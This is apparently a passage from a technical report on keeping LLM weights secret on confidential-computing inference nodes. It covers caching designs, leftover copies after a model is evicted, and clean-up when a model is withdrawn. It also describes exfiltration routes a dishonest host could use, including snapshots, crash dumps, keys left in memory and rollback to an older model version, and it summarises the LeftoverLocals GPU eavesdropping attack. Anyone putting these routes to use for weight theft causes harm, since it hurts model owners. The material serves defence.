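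MiniMax-M2.7, with 229 billion weights, is the model in Asad and Grunseid's main results that is closest to the running example. Like DeepSeek-V3, it uses only some of its weights for each token. A service that needs 50 ordinary nodes would need 52 confidential ones with a 3% loss, or 77 with a 35% loss.

The 3% loss applies to prompts of 1,024 tokens with answers of 2,048. For answers of 256 tokens, the loss was about 14%, because the GPUs exchange most of their data while processing the prompt, which takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short. An owner whose customers mainly want one-word classifications can expect a loss closer to 14%.

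Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company that stands to benefit from a low number. They describe their set-up in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and they publish the bad results with the good ones. But they didn't measure how long attestation or starting the CVM takes, so their results don't show how quickly a crashed replica returns to service. They also assumed the system was secure.

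NVIDIA's test on B300s supports the low figures, though NVIDIA also has an interest in the result. The test used patched software too, and its headline figure of "up to 98%" of normal performance is close to the best case. At 128 simultaneous requests with short prompts, output was 7.5% lower than normal.

The H100 results in the table come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). The paper reports losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, but it divides the difference by the confidential rate. Measured against the ordinary rate, as in the other tests, the losses are 15% for Mistral-7B and 17% for Qwen3-30B. The larger model also reached its maximum load earlier, at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. Wang and colleagues didn't measure where the time went, so the higher losses could come from the older GPU or from software without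 the patches. They suggest reserving 15 to 25% extra capacity on similar machines and then testing with real traffic.

In all these tests, the whole model stays in GPU memory. Some services save GPU memory by leaving part of the weights on the host and fetching them for every step. If a GPU had to fetch 10 GB per step, the transfer would take a second in confidential mode and about 0.2 seconds without it. Asad and Grunseid advise against keeping weights on the host in this way on confidential nodes.

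### PCIe link encryption: TDISP and IDE

Chip makers are working on a replacement for bounce buffers. In the planned design, SPDM establishes the GPU's identity, the TDISP standard governs how the CVM accepts the GPU as a trusted device, and hardware encrypts the PCIe traffic using the IDE standard. The GPU could then fetch weights directly from the CVM's memory. Software would no longer have to encrypt each piece, which should remove the limit of one core per GPU.

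The CPU must support this too, through TDX Connect on Intel and SEV-TIO on AMD. Gu and colleagues report that the first support for link encryption and device authentication entered the Linux kernel with version 6.19 in February 2026, with more to follow. According to the release notes they cite for NVIDIA's driver 590, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still used only bounce buffers. Asad and Grunseid, who tested the later driver 595, also write that TDISP wasn't yet shipping for their system. An owner who rents a Hopper or Blackwell node should therefore expect bounce buffers, even if the hardware specifications mention TDISP.

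Link encryption would also restore some direct transfers. Confidential mode currently blocks network cards from writing directly to GPU memory, so data from another server has to pass through the CPU at both ends. If the network card and the GPU both supported TDISP, the CVM could admit both and let them exchange data directly. IDE protects only the link, so software would still have to decrypt the checkpoint with the DEK, and the weights in HBM would gain no extra protection.

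### TPUs, Trainium and AMD accelerators

These findings are about NVIDIA's GPUs and don't carry over to Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips or AMD's accelerators, which have their own drivers, links and memory systems. Gu and colleagues mention confidential computing designs for two other kinds of chip, IPUs and NPUs, and note that researchers generally have more freedom to change that hardware than they do with a commercial GPU.

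Product names can mislead a model owner about whether an accelerator is protected. SEV-SNP on an AMD processor is not evidence that an AMD accelerator protects its own memory, and a NitroTPM check on an AWS machine does not replace a signed report from its Trainium chips. Google's Private AI Compute runs on Google's own accelerators, but a model owner would still have to ask whether the link to the TPU is encrypted and who can read the TPU's memory.

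The answer matters even if only a few nodes use such a chip. *CloakLM* points out that one node without confidential computing is enough to break the protection of a model spread over several nodes. The same is true when each node holds a full replica. If 49 nodes have GPUs in confidential mode and the fiftieth has an accelerator whose memory the host can read, the operator can copy all 671 GB from that node.

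## Copies kept on serving nodes for speed

Operators cache models, keeping copies on a node's drives or in its memory, so that they load faster. Downloading the 671 GB checkpoint over the node's link of 100 gigabits per second takes at least 54 seconds. Reading it from four local drives in parallel, at 7 GB per second each, takes about 24 seconds. If the weights are already in host memory, only the encrypted transfer to the GPUs remains, which takes about 8.4 seconds.

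A cache is most useful when many loads happen at once, or when a company serves many models from the same GPUs and loads each one only on demand. For example, if all 50 nodes restart after a power failure without a cache, they need to load 33.6 TB from object storage at the same time. But each cached copy is another place where someone might find the weights, and the KMS may have no control over that copy.

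### How much time a cache saves

Fu, Xue and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *ServerlessLLM* that GPU servers have a lot of idle storage. A server with eight GPUs can have up to 4 TB of memory, enough for five models the size of the example, and 64 TB of fast drives, enough for 95. To speed up cold starts, which are launches of a model on a node where it isn't running, ServerlessLLM keeps checkpoints on these drives in a format designed for fast loading and holds some of them in host memory. It also gives priority to servers that already have a model when choosing where to start it. ServerlessLLM loaded models 3.6 to 8.2 times as fast as two common loaders reading from the same drives, so better software accounted for much of the gain.

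Better software has also made downloads faster, which weakens the case for caching. In AWS's *Fast model loading for AI inference on Amazon EKS*, a 203 GiB model took 423 seconds to load from S3 with the default settings of Run:ai Model Streamer, a widely used loader, and 25 seconds with better settings. Copying a model of about 200 GB to a local drive and then loading it took 45 seconds. Loading a copy already on the drive took about 20 seconds, only 5 seconds less than streaming from S3. At those rates, the example checkpoint would take about 84 seconds to load from S3 and 67 seconds from the drive. The 30-second saving in the running example therefore depends on software that uses the drives' full speed.

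The type of disk matters too. AWS gives a read speed of about 1 GiB per second for its network-attached disks. At that speed, the example would take over ten minutes to load, far longer than a new download. Using Run:ai Model Streamer, NVIDIA loaded a 15 GB model in 4.9 seconds from S3, compared with 7.5 and 14.3 seconds from two kinds of cloud disk.

Loading is also only part of a cold start. In *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that loading took only 5 to 11% of cold-start time for models of 1 to 14 billion weights. Most of the rest went into compiling the model for the GPU, measuring memory and starting programs. *PipeBoost* (2025) gives a share of 95.2%, but compares loading only with the time to process the prompt. Loading dominates for large models. In *InstantInfer*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) measured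 a start-up time of around 300 seconds for models with over 400 billion weights.

| Test | Model | Source of the weights | Loading | Total start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Local drive | 6.9 s | 74 s |
| NVIDIA, Run:ai Model Streamer | Llama 3 8B | S3 | 4.9 s | 23 s |
| AWS, default settings | Llama-4-Scout | S3 | 423 s | 457 s |
| AWS, better settings | Llama-4-Scout | S3 | 25 s | 59 s |
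| Yuan and colleagues, standard vLLM | Qwen3-235B | Fast network storage | 162 s | 236 s |

The AWS totals include only loading and compiling.

Yuan and colleagues' loader, InstantInfer, started four models 3.2 to 7.2 times as fast as the standard programs. The largest, DeepSeek-R1, is the size of the running example and was loaded onto eight GPUs. When storage delivered 50 GB per second, keeping the weights in host memory made InstantInfer's loading only 1.4 to 1.8 times faster. An owner with a fast network and a good loader may therefore not need a cache, and would then have fewer copies to protect.

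Even where a cache would help, the model may not be in it. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which the model was missing from host memory in 20 to 46% of ServerlessLLM's loads, most often because the service was adding servers for a popular model.

### Six kinds of deliberate copy

| Copy | Normally plaintext? |
|---|---|
| Downloaded checkpoint on a local drive | Yes with server-side encryption; no if the owner encrypted it and the node saves it unchanged |
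| Converted or quantised version | Yes |
| Container layer | Yes, once the node has unpacked it |
| Shared network volume | Yes, for every machine that mounts it |
| Pool in host memory | Yes, though a CVM's memory encryption hides it from the host |
| Copy served to other nodes | Yes, if it comes from a running model |

An operator may not realise that the downloaded copy exists. Microsoft (2026) explains that the default loader first saves the whole model from Azure's object storage to the local disk, then reads it into GPU memory. Run:ai Model Streamer skips the disk, but it reads ordinary safetensors files, so an owner who uses client-side encryption would have to add a decryption step.

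Conversion creates further copies. According to Yuan and colleagues, ServerlessLLM needs a separate version of the weights for each way of dividing a model among GPUs. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, and a four-bit version of the example model would take up about 336 GB. That version would probably still be useful to a thief, since it should perform nearly as well and run on half as many GPUs. The conversion program must read plaintext and normally writes plaintext too. Neither the original encryption nor the owner's signature covers its output.

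Encrypted container images have a similar problem, because on an ordinary node the container software decrypts the layers and unpacks them to a local disk as plain files. The NVIDIA design for Confidential Containers instead fetches and unpacks the layers inside the CVM's protected memory. If the image contains the weights, this could take 671 GB of memory before the inference program loads anything.

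Nodes can also get the weights from each other. The NVIDIA reference architecture for inference includes ModelExpress, which lets a new node copy weights from one that already has them, so that 50 nodes don't all download the same file. Kim and colleagues let several servers read one copy in a shared memory pool, which they emulated on two servers. Either method can spread plaintext weights beyond the node that received the DEK.

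### vLLM's sleep mode

Sleep mode removes a model from the GPU without stopping the inference program. According to vLLM's *Sleep Mode*, level 1 copies the weights to host memory, while level 2 discards them and reloads them later. Both levels discard the KV cache, the intermediate results the model stores for current conversations.

vLLM (2025) measured how long two small models took to become available again on an A100 GPU:

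| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Full restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.26 s | 0.85 s | 37.6 s |
| Phi-3-vision | 0.82 s | 2.58 s | 58.1 s |

Level 2 rereads the weights from disk but is still far faster than a restart, so most of the time saved comes from keeping the program and its compiled code ready.

In level 1 sleep, the example model keeps 671 GB of plaintext weights in host memory. On an ordinary host, an administrator can copy them even if the model has been idle for days. The model can also wake without a key, so if the owner disables the KEK at noon, a replica in level 1 sleep can still return to service at 12:30. Waking from level 2 requires reloading the checkpoint, which fails if the node has neither the DEK to decrypt it nor a plaintext copy on disk.

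Level 2 still keeps any weights that the operator has chosen to preserve, as well as data computed from weights. If one block of memory contains both weights and other data, vLLM backs up the whole block. The 2025 post describes what remains as small buffers of a few megabytes, but the current documentation gives 2.35 GiB per GPU for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on four GPUs. The documentation doesn't specify how much of that is weights, so an owner shouldn't assume that host memory is free of them.

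The operator triggers sleep with a web request, and vLLM warns against exposing this interface outside a trusted network. Anyone who could reach it on an ordinary node could move the weights into host memory, where they may be easier to copy.

### Why disk encryption doesn't stop the host's administrator

If a node stores the decrypted checkpoint on an encrypted drive, the host's administrator can copy the weights while the drive is mounted, meaning its files are available to programs. The operating system decrypts the files as they are read, so the copy contains 671 GB of plaintext. File permissions don't prevent this, because an administrator can override them. The administrator can also take the disk key from the operating system's memory and use it later to decrypt a stolen drive.

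Even against theft, the protection from drive encryption depends on where the key is stored. Many servers unlock their drives automatically at start-up, so a thief who takes the whole server may get the key along with the drive.

To keep the plaintext from the administrator, a CVM has to unlock the disk instead of the host.

### Three ways to cache an encrypted model

A node can cache the original ciphertext and decrypt it for every load. It can cache plaintext on an encrypted disk. Or it can decrypt the checkpoint once and encrypt it again under a random key that exists only in that node's memory.

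| | Original ciphertext | Plaintext on an encrypted disk | Re-encrypted under a temporary key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load from the cache | About 24 s | About 24 s | About 24 s |
| Requests to the owner's KMS | One per load, unless the node keeps the DEK | One, before the first load | One after each restart of the node |
| Stolen drive | Ciphertext, readable with the DEK | Ciphertext, unless the thief also has the disk key | Ciphertext, useless once the node loses power |
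| Compromised ordinary host | Ciphertext on the drive; plaintext and the DEK in memory during a load | Plaintext at any time | Ciphertext on the drive, but the key is in memory |
| Compromised host, with the cache inside a CVM | Ciphertext | Ciphertext, if only the CVM can unlock the disk | Ciphertext |

The options differ little in speed. Each needs nine or ten CPU cores, decrypting 3 GB per second per core, to keep up with the drives' read speed. Re-encryption needs about five more cores during the first load to keep up with the download, and the drives also have to write at 12.5 GB per second.

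Caching the original ciphertext gives the owner more control than keeping plaintext on an encrypted disk. If the node discards the DEK after each load, the owner can block the next load by disabling the KEK, but the node can't load the weights while the KMS is down. Plaintext on an encrypted disk remains available during an outage because loading it doesn't depend on the KMS, which also means the owner can't revoke it through the KMS.

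A node that often switches models could avoid repeated requests by keeping the DEK in memory, but the DEK opens every copy of the checkpoint, including the one in object storage. A temporary key opens only the copy on that node, so an intruder who steals it also needs the contents of that node's drive. Re-encryption therefore suits a node that loads the same model 40 times a day. It suits a node that restarts before every load poorly, because each restart destroys the temporary key and the node has to download all 671 GB again.

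Re-encryption also works well for storing converted weights. The node can encrypt them with the temporary key instead of leaving them in plaintext, and later loads skip the conversion.

On an ordinary host, none of the designs protects a running model, because the administrator can read the weights in GPU memory. The designs do differ in how well they protect models that are stored but not running. A node with 64 TB of drives could hold 95 plaintext models the size of the example while serving only one, and an intruder could take them all. If the drives held the original ciphertext and the node had discarded the DEKs, the intruder could immediately take only the running model and would need the KMS to unwrap the DEKs for the other 94.

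### Using a disk that the host controls

A CVM usually has no drive of its own. The host provides one, and can read, change or delete whatever is on it. NVIDIA's validated server for confidential virtual machines includes local drives for "encrypted-artifact workflows", but the encryption has to happen inside the CVM to keep the host out. A cache under a temporary key could work like this:

1. The CVM starts, passes attestation and receives the DEK.
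2. Software inside the CVM generates a random cache key and keeps it in protected memory.
3. It decrypts each chunk of the checkpoint, encrypts it again under the cache key and writes the result to the host's drive.
4. For a later load, it reads the chunk into protected memory, checks the tag and only then uses the weights.

The host can still see how large the cache is and when the CVM reads it. It can also delete the cache, and the CVM then has to download the checkpoint again. NVIDIA says that confidential computing doesn't guarantee availability.

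In Confidential Containers, a component inside the CVM called the Confidential Data Hub manages encrypted storage, so the inference program can use ordinary file operations. NVIDIA warns that someone who manipulates the mounts, the settings that connect folders to disks, can expose the program to malicious storage. For example, the host could connect an ordinary shared folder at "/models", where the program expects an encrypted volume. If the program saves decrypted weights there, the host can read them without breaking the CVM. The software should refuse to write until it confirms that the volume uses the right key. The policy that restricts the host's commands to the CVM should also specify which mounts the CVM accepts.

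### Sharing a cache between machines

The original ciphertext is the easiest copy to share. All 50 nodes can read it from one network volume or pass it to each other, and each node still has to get the DEK from the key broker. The machines that store and transfer the file don't have to be trusted to keep the weights secret.

Sharing plaintext weights between nodes can bypass the release policy. In the earlier example, the broker refused machine 2 because its firmware was too old. If machine 1 sent machine 2 the weights over an encrypted connection without checking its firmware, machine 2 would have them despite the refusal. A node that sends plaintext to others must apply the owner's whole policy to each recipient and receive policy updates as quickly as the broker does. It is simpler for the node to send ciphertext and let the broker decide whether to release the key.

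Nodes that share a re-encrypted cache must share its key. The owner can have the broker release a common cache key to approved nodes, but then one compromised node exposes the cache for all of them. If several nodes write to the cache, they have to avoid reusing an IV, for instance by including a node number in each one. Letting only one node write is safer, and the others can check its signature on what they read.

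A memory pool like Kim and colleagues' would need changes to hold private weights. In their design, GPUs copy weights directly from the pool as they would from host memory. Each CVM's memory is encrypted with its own key, so a pool that several servers can read can't have that protection. The pool would have to store the weights as ciphertext, and each CVM would have to decrypt its own copy, which would lose some of the speed.

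### Altered and outdated copies

An attacker who can write to a cache may be able to change the model without reading it. They could replace the weights with a version that gives false answers to certain questions, or corrupt a file so that it exploits a bug in the loader. Authentication tags on the chunks detect these changes if the attacker doesn't have the key, but plaintext caches and ordinary disk encryption don't include such tags. Fast loading can also depend on skipping integrity checks. In its comparison of loaders, NVIDIA tested CoreWeave's Tensorizer without its optional hashing, so the published times don't include that check.

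A loader that verifies the file's signature once and then memory-maps the file can still use altered weights. The operating system may drop parts of the file from memory and read them from disk again later, so a host that controls the disk could supply the correct weights during the check and different ones afterwards. To prevent this, the CVM has to copy the weights into protected memory, check that copy and use it without reading from the disk again.

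A node can also load an outdated copy, because its signature and tags are still valid. Suppose version 2 of model A explains how to make a weapon, and the owner replaces it with version 3, which refuses. A dishonest operator could restore last month's disk contents so that the node loads version 2 from its cache. The loader can prevent this by checking the cached copy's version, as it does for the original checkpoint.

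A temporary key prevents the host from putting back copies from before the last restart. To detect outdated chunks written since then, the CVM can keep the current tag of every chunk in protected memory. If the host puts back an older chunk, it won't match the current tag. Each tag is 16 bytes, so the tags for 9,999 chunks take up only about 160 kB.

Nodes can also serve outdated copies by accident. If each node looks for a file called "model-A-latest", those that already have one may skip the download, so three of the 50 nodes could go on serving last month's model. Naming each cached file after a hash of its contents avoids this, provided the deployment configuration states which hash to load.

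The compiled code is the smallest cached file, at about 15 MiB, but may be the most dangerous one to alter. AWS recommends saving it on the node's local drive, which cuts the compilation step from 53 seconds to 4 for a 64 GiB model. AWS considers this safe because the same software, hardware and settings produce valid code every time, but that doesn't account for an attacker who can write to the drive. The compiled code runs next to the plaintext weights, and the launch measurement doesn't cover it if the node loads it from disk after starting. A dishonest host could therefore run its own code inside a CVM that had passed attestation.

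The owner can prevent this by including the compiled code in the approved image or signing it separately. Kim and colleagues found that independent compilations differed in a few bytes that record timing measurements, so requiring two of them to match would be difficult.

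## What remains after a model is evicted

Besides the caches that operators keep on purpose, serving a model leaves unintended copies, because computers usually free memory and disk space without erasing the data stored there. If an operator removes the example model from a node to make room for another, much of the 671 GB may still be readable an hour later.

### Six words for getting rid of data

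Engineers use several words for removing data, but only sanitisation and cryptographic erasure mean that nobody can recover it.

- Eviction removes a model from active memory or from a cache to make room.
- Deallocation returns memory to an allocator, a driver or the operating system, which can then give it to another program.
- Deletion removes a file's entry from the file system and marks its space as free.
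- Overwriting puts new values where the old ones were.
- Sanitisation makes recovering the data infeasible for a given level of effort, as Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, define it for NIST.
- Cryptographic erasure is sanitisation of encrypted data by destroying every copy of its key.

Evicting a model normally means deallocating or deleting its weights, and neither changes the stored bits. For example, when a program drops a 132 MB weight matrix from the GPU, PyTorch usually keeps the memory for reuse. *CloakLM* notes that such memory can stay allocated for a long time and pass to other tensors, requests or users.

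### Leftovers on the host

Linux normally clears a page of memory when it gives the page to a new program, not when the old program frees it. The next program therefore can't read the weights, but the host's administrator can, and on a node with 2 TB of memory the old values may remain for days. An optional kernel setting clears memory as soon as a program frees it, but slows the system somewhat.

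Plaintext files that the loader has read stay in the page cache until the system needs the space or somebody deletes the files. Emptying the page cache by command frees the memory but doesn't erase the weights from it. Swap space also keeps its contents after a program exits. If the operating system encrypts swap under a random key that it generates at each boot, a restart makes the old contents unreadable.

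Crash dumps, the copies of memory that an operating system may save when a program fails, are easier to overlook and can include the DEK. Debugging tools can also dump GPU memory, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention memory dumps as a way around an accelerator's isolation. Engineers often copy these files to another machine or send them to a supplier, so cleaning the node may not remove every copy.

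A snapshot records a virtual machine's disk, and sometimes its memory, at one moment. Deleting a checkpoint doesn't remove it from earlier snapshots or backups. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups can expose the weights.

Programs also easily leave copies of the DEK in memory. AES software expands a 256-bit key into 240 bytes of round keys, and the first 32 bytes are the key itself. A loader that overwrites its DEK but not the round keys therefore leaves the DEK in memory. Compilers can also remove the instruction that overwrites a key, because the program never uses that memory again. Programmers therefore need a clearing function that compilers won't remove.

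| Where weights or keys remain | What clears them, and when | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | An overwrite by the program, driver or firmware, or a loss of power | The operator in ordinary mode; in confidential mode, mostly the manufacturer |
| Freed host memory | The operating system, when it reuses the page | The host's administrator |
| Page cache | Reuse of the memory after the system drops the file's pages | The host's administrator |
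| Swap | Later writes, or a restart if the swap key is temporary | The host's administrator |
| Crash dumps | Sanitising every drive that holds a copy | Whoever runs those machines |
| Snapshots | The storage operator, on request or on a schedule | The storage operator; a customer can see only what the service lists |
| Deleted files on flash drives | The drive itself, at a time it chooses or on a sanitise command | The operator sees whether the command finished; the manufacturer knows what it does |
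| Backups | Expiry and sanitisation, or destruction of their key | Whoever runs the backup system |
| DEK in a process's memory | The program, if it overwrites every copy | Anyone who can review its source code |

In this table, a remote model owner's main role is to review source code. On an ordinary node, the owner must trust the operator for the rest, while a confidential node's launch measurement at least shows that the program that started was the one reviewed.

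### Clearing GPU memory

Usually nothing clears HBM when the same program reuses it, so a new tensor can occupy memory that still contains old weights. When the memory passes to another program, the model's owner relies on the GPU's driver to clear it.

Drivers haven't always done this well. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), from the security company Trail of Bits, cites academic work in which NVIDIA GPUs leaked data between programs through several kinds of memory. Other researchers had partly reconstructed images from another program's leftover graphics data. NVIDIA told Trail of Bits that the flaw described in *LeftoverLocals* didn't affect its GPUs, perhaps because the earlier research had already made it aware of such leaks. But that flaw involved a different memory from HBM, so NVIDIA's answer is weak evidence about whether weights remain in HBM.

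According to NVIDIA's post on its H100 GPUs, the GPU resets when a tenant leaves a confidential session, and its firmware clears its state and memory. The host triggers this reset and could delay it, but the GPU's firewall should block the host's access until the reset happens. In ordinary mode, an owner shouldn't assume that a reset clears the memory. The memory chips stay powered during a reset, so old values can survive unless firmware or a driver overwrites them. HBM does lose its contents when the power is cut.

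The inference program can also overwrite the weights before it frees the memory that holds them. An H200 can write to its memory at up to about 4.8 TB per second, so clearing 84 GB would take about 18 milliseconds. The program has to do this before deallocation because it can't request the same physical memory again afterwards.

An operator can test whether the driver leaks data between programs by filling GPU memory with a recognisable pattern, ending the program, and running a second program that searches for the pattern in memory it hasn't written to. Finding the pattern proves a leak, but a failed search is reassuring only for the driver, GPU and way of ending the program that were tested. A crash, for example, might take a different route through the driver from a normal exit.

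### LeftoverLocals

In January 2024, Trail of Bits disclosed a flaw that let one program read what another had left in a GPU's local memory. Local memory is a small, fast memory inside the GPU's computing units, separate from the large memory that holds the model. It totals about 5 MB on the AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the desktop GPU used in the main demonstration.

In the basic test, which resembles the one above, one program repeatedly filled local memory with a chosen number, such as 123, and another read local memory without writing to it first. Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found the leak on GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD. Google confirmed it on some Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices weren't affected, and the researchers didn't observe the leak on Intel hardware.

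The demonstration eavesdropped on a chat with a model of 7 billion weights, in two stages:

1. Identify the model. GPUs often multiply large matrices in small tiles, which they hold in local memory. The attacker's program could read about 5.5 MB at a time, or 181 MB over the model's 33 layers. About 80 MB of this was weights, less than 2% of the model. That is enough to recognise a publicly available model, which the attacker can then download in full.
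2. Recover the answer. The last layer multiplies about 128 MB of weights by an input of about 4 KB. The whole input fits in local memory, so the attacker could steal it, multiply it by the downloaded weights and read the victim's answer with only a few errors.

LeftoverLocals recovered the model's answers and a small part of its weights. The second stage of the attack would fail against a private model, because the attacker could not download a copy. The attacker also needs to run a program on the victim's GPU, which an operator can prevent by giving each model its own GPUs. The researchers had replaced one of the inference program's multiplication routines with a more typical one to keep the demonstration simple.

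Even so, the leak crossed program and container boundaries. The attacker's GPU code can be under ten lines long, and the victim would have had little chance of noticing.

Vendors were slow to fix the problem. By January 2024, Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 processors, but a MacBook Air with an M2 was still vulnerable. Qualcomm had a firmware patch for some devices, Imagination had released a fix in December 2023, and AMD was still investigating.

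AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, last revised in July 2025, describes an operating mode that stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears registers between them. AMD began releasing the mode in May 2024, but an administrator has to turn it on. The fix for leaks between virtual machines also came in May 2024 for the MI300X, a data-centre GPU, while the older MI210 needed a driver and firmware update dated June 2025. A model owner who rents AMD GPUs should ask for the driver version and whether the mode is on. AMD expects the mode to slow work mainly where several programs would otherwise have run together, so a single model that fills the GPU should lose little speed.

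Where no fix was available, Trail of Bits advised programmers to clear local memory at the end of every GPU program that uses it. As with clearing a DEK, the compiler may remove the clearing instructions. The clearing is also hard to verify, since few tools can analyse compiled GPU code.

### Destroying a key or clearing the memory

A CVM's host memory and its GPU memory need different treatment when the machine ends. For a piece of the weights *P* at address *a*, the two kinds of chip contain:

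host memory: *C* = Encrypt(*K*, *a*, *P*)

GPU memory: *P*

The CVM's temporary memory key stays inside the processor. When the CVM ends and the processor destroys this key, all data encrypted with it becomes unreadable at once, including the page cache, freed buffers and any forgotten copies of the DEK, even if their locations are unknown. HBM holds plaintext behind access control, so there is no key to destroy. Clearing it requires overwriting all 84 GB on each GPU or cutting the GPU's power.

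Clearing HBM is fast, but it can leave weights behind if a GPU stops responding or the clearing program misses a region. A missed region in host memory doesn't matter once the key is gone, because the weights there are encrypted.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list cold boot attacks among the physical risks to a trusted execution environment. The attacker restarts the machine or removes its memory modules before their contents fade. This can expose weights and keys on an ordinary node, but the attacker gets ciphertext from the memory of a confidential virtual machine.

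All of this depends on the CVM having ended. A host can pause it instead, and the processor may then keep *K* indefinitely. The host still sees only ciphertext, but a flaw discovered later could expose the weights. The owner can't easily tell a paused CVM from a finished one, because neither sends messages. The best available evidence is a final message from the approved software, sent just before it exits, confirming that it has overwritten the weights and the DEK.

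### NIST's guidelines and flash drives

Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft of July 2025 sorts sanitisation into three methods. "Clear" overwrites or resets the storage through its normal interface, which stops simple attempts at recovery. "Purge" makes recovery infeasible even with the best laboratory techniques and may leave the drive usable. "Destroy" protects the data equally well but leaves the drive unusable. The draft counts RAM as a storage medium but recommends focusing on media that keep data without power, so it offers little guidance on HBM.

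Overwriting a file on a flash drive doesn't reliably erase it. The drive spreads writes over its cells to even out wear, so the new data usually goes to different cells from the old. It also has spare cells that the operating system can't address. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical space, of which users can access 900 GB. At that ratio, a node with 64 TB of accessible space would have another 8.8 TB that users can't access, enough for 13 copies of the example checkpoint. Overwriting a drive many times, once a common practice, adds very little protection, and the draft advises against it.

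A better option is the drive's own sanitise command, which can reach cells that ordinary writes can't, though the operator must trust that the manufacturer implemented it correctly. The command usually acts on the whole drive, so the operator has to move any other models elsewhere first. Some encrypted drives use a separate key for each partition and can erase one partition by destroying its key.

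Cryptographic erasure typically takes a fraction of a second, however large the drive is. For the weights, it works only under two conditions:

1. Nobody has ever written plaintext weights to the medium. If an operator turned on encryption after caching a plaintext checkpoint, old cells may still contain the plaintext. The draft rules out cryptographic erasure in this case, and also when nobody knows whether it happened.
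2. Every copy of the key is gone. A wrapped DEK may remain if every copy of the KEK that can unwrap it is gone too.

Destroying the KEK doesn't stop someone from decrypting the weights with a DEK that one of 50 nodes left in a crash dump. Chandramouli and Hibbard are cautious about keys stored outside the drive, such as in backups, and about encryption software that leaves keys in ordinary files. They advise combining cryptographic erasure with another method unless the organisation is confident that it has destroyed all copies of the key.

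NIST published the final version of its media sanitization guidelines on September 26, 2025, replacing those from 2014. According to the announcement, NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), the guidelines leave the details of most techniques, but not cryptographic erasure, to IEEE 2883, an engineering standard, or another approved specification. The final version adds guidance on destroying keys and on when externally managed keys, such as a KEK in a KMS, may be acceptable.

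Cryptographic erasure may be the only practical choice for cloud storage, because customers can't reach the physical drives. A customer can destroy the keys without the provider's help if they encrypted the checkpoint before uploading it. If they relied on default server-side encryption instead, they have no key to destroy and must trust the provider to delete the data.

The draft also distinguishes verifying that a command finished from validating that it removed the right data. An overwrite of the 900 GB drive could finish without errors and still leave old weights in the other 124 GB.

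### A model withdrawn at noon

Suppose the owner discovers that model A can help someone build a weapon and withdraws it. The owner disables the key-encryption key (KEK), and the operator stops the model on every node.

The loader on one ordinary node had saved the decrypted checkpoint on an unencrypted flash drive. The operator deletes that file at noon, but the storage system took a snapshot of the drive the night before. Another node ran the model in a confidential virtual machine (CVM) with the GPUs in confidential mode. Its drive held only the original ciphertext, and the CVM's approved image disabled swap and crash dumps. The operator has shut down this CVM but hasn't yet reset the GPUs.

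The table shows what the operator's administrator might read at 12:01.

| Place | Ordinary node | Confidential node |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | Up to 671 GB of weights, unless the driver has cleared it | Nothing, though plaintext remains behind the GPUs' firewalls |
| Host memory | Leftover weights and perhaps the DEK | Ciphertext whose key is gone |
| Swap and crash dumps | Any weights or keys they captured | Nothing |
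| Local drive | Much or all of the deleted checkpoint, using recovery software | The encrypted checkpoint |
| Last night's snapshot | 671 GB of plaintext | The encrypted checkpoint |
| Object storage | The encrypted checkpoint and its wrapped DEK | The same |

The deleted file may be harder to recover if the drive has already erased the freed cells, but the snapshot makes recovery unnecessary. If the administrator finds the DEK in the ordinary node's memory, they can also decrypt the copy on the confidential node's drive. The owner therefore has to clean up every node that received the DEK, in this order:

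1. Block new loads. The owner keeps the KEK disabled and removes model A from the release policy. Otherwise a node could load the model again after the clean-up.
2. Overwrite while the program still controls the memory. If possible, the inference program should clear the weights in HBM, its host buffers and every copy of the DEK before it exits. At 12:01 in this example it is too late, so the next step has to cover HBM.
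3. Clear the GPUs. The operator resets the confidential node's GPUs and cuts the power to the ordinary node's GPUs before anyone else uses them. Any CVM that is only paused has to end.
4. Find the other copies. The operator deletes snapshots, backups, crash dumps, shared caches and any weights left in host memory by sleep mode. Copies on other machines need the same treatment as those on the node.
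5. Sanitise the drives that held plaintext. The operator moves other data away and runs each drive's sanitise command. Doing this before step 2 would be risky, because a running program could write more weights to swap or to a crash dump.
6. Switch off the ordinary host for several minutes. This clears freed memory and the page cache. If the operator did it before deleting the files, a backup program could read them into memory again after the restart.
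7. Destroy the keys. The owner first re-encrypts anything it wants to keep and gives other models that share the KEK a new one. It then destroys the old KEK and every remaining copy of the DEK, including any in backups of the KMS.

The confidential node needs only steps 1, 3 and 7, plus a check that no copies exist elsewhere. Step 7 can take the longest because a cloud KMS delays key deletion. The owner should restrict and monitor permission to re-enable the KEK until the deletion is final.

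The owner can confirm steps 1 and 7 in its own KMS, but needs the operator's records for the drives. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend a certificate for each sanitised device that lists its serial number, the method, the tool and the person who checked the result. If all 50 nodes were ordinary nodes with four drives each, the owner would need 200 certificates.
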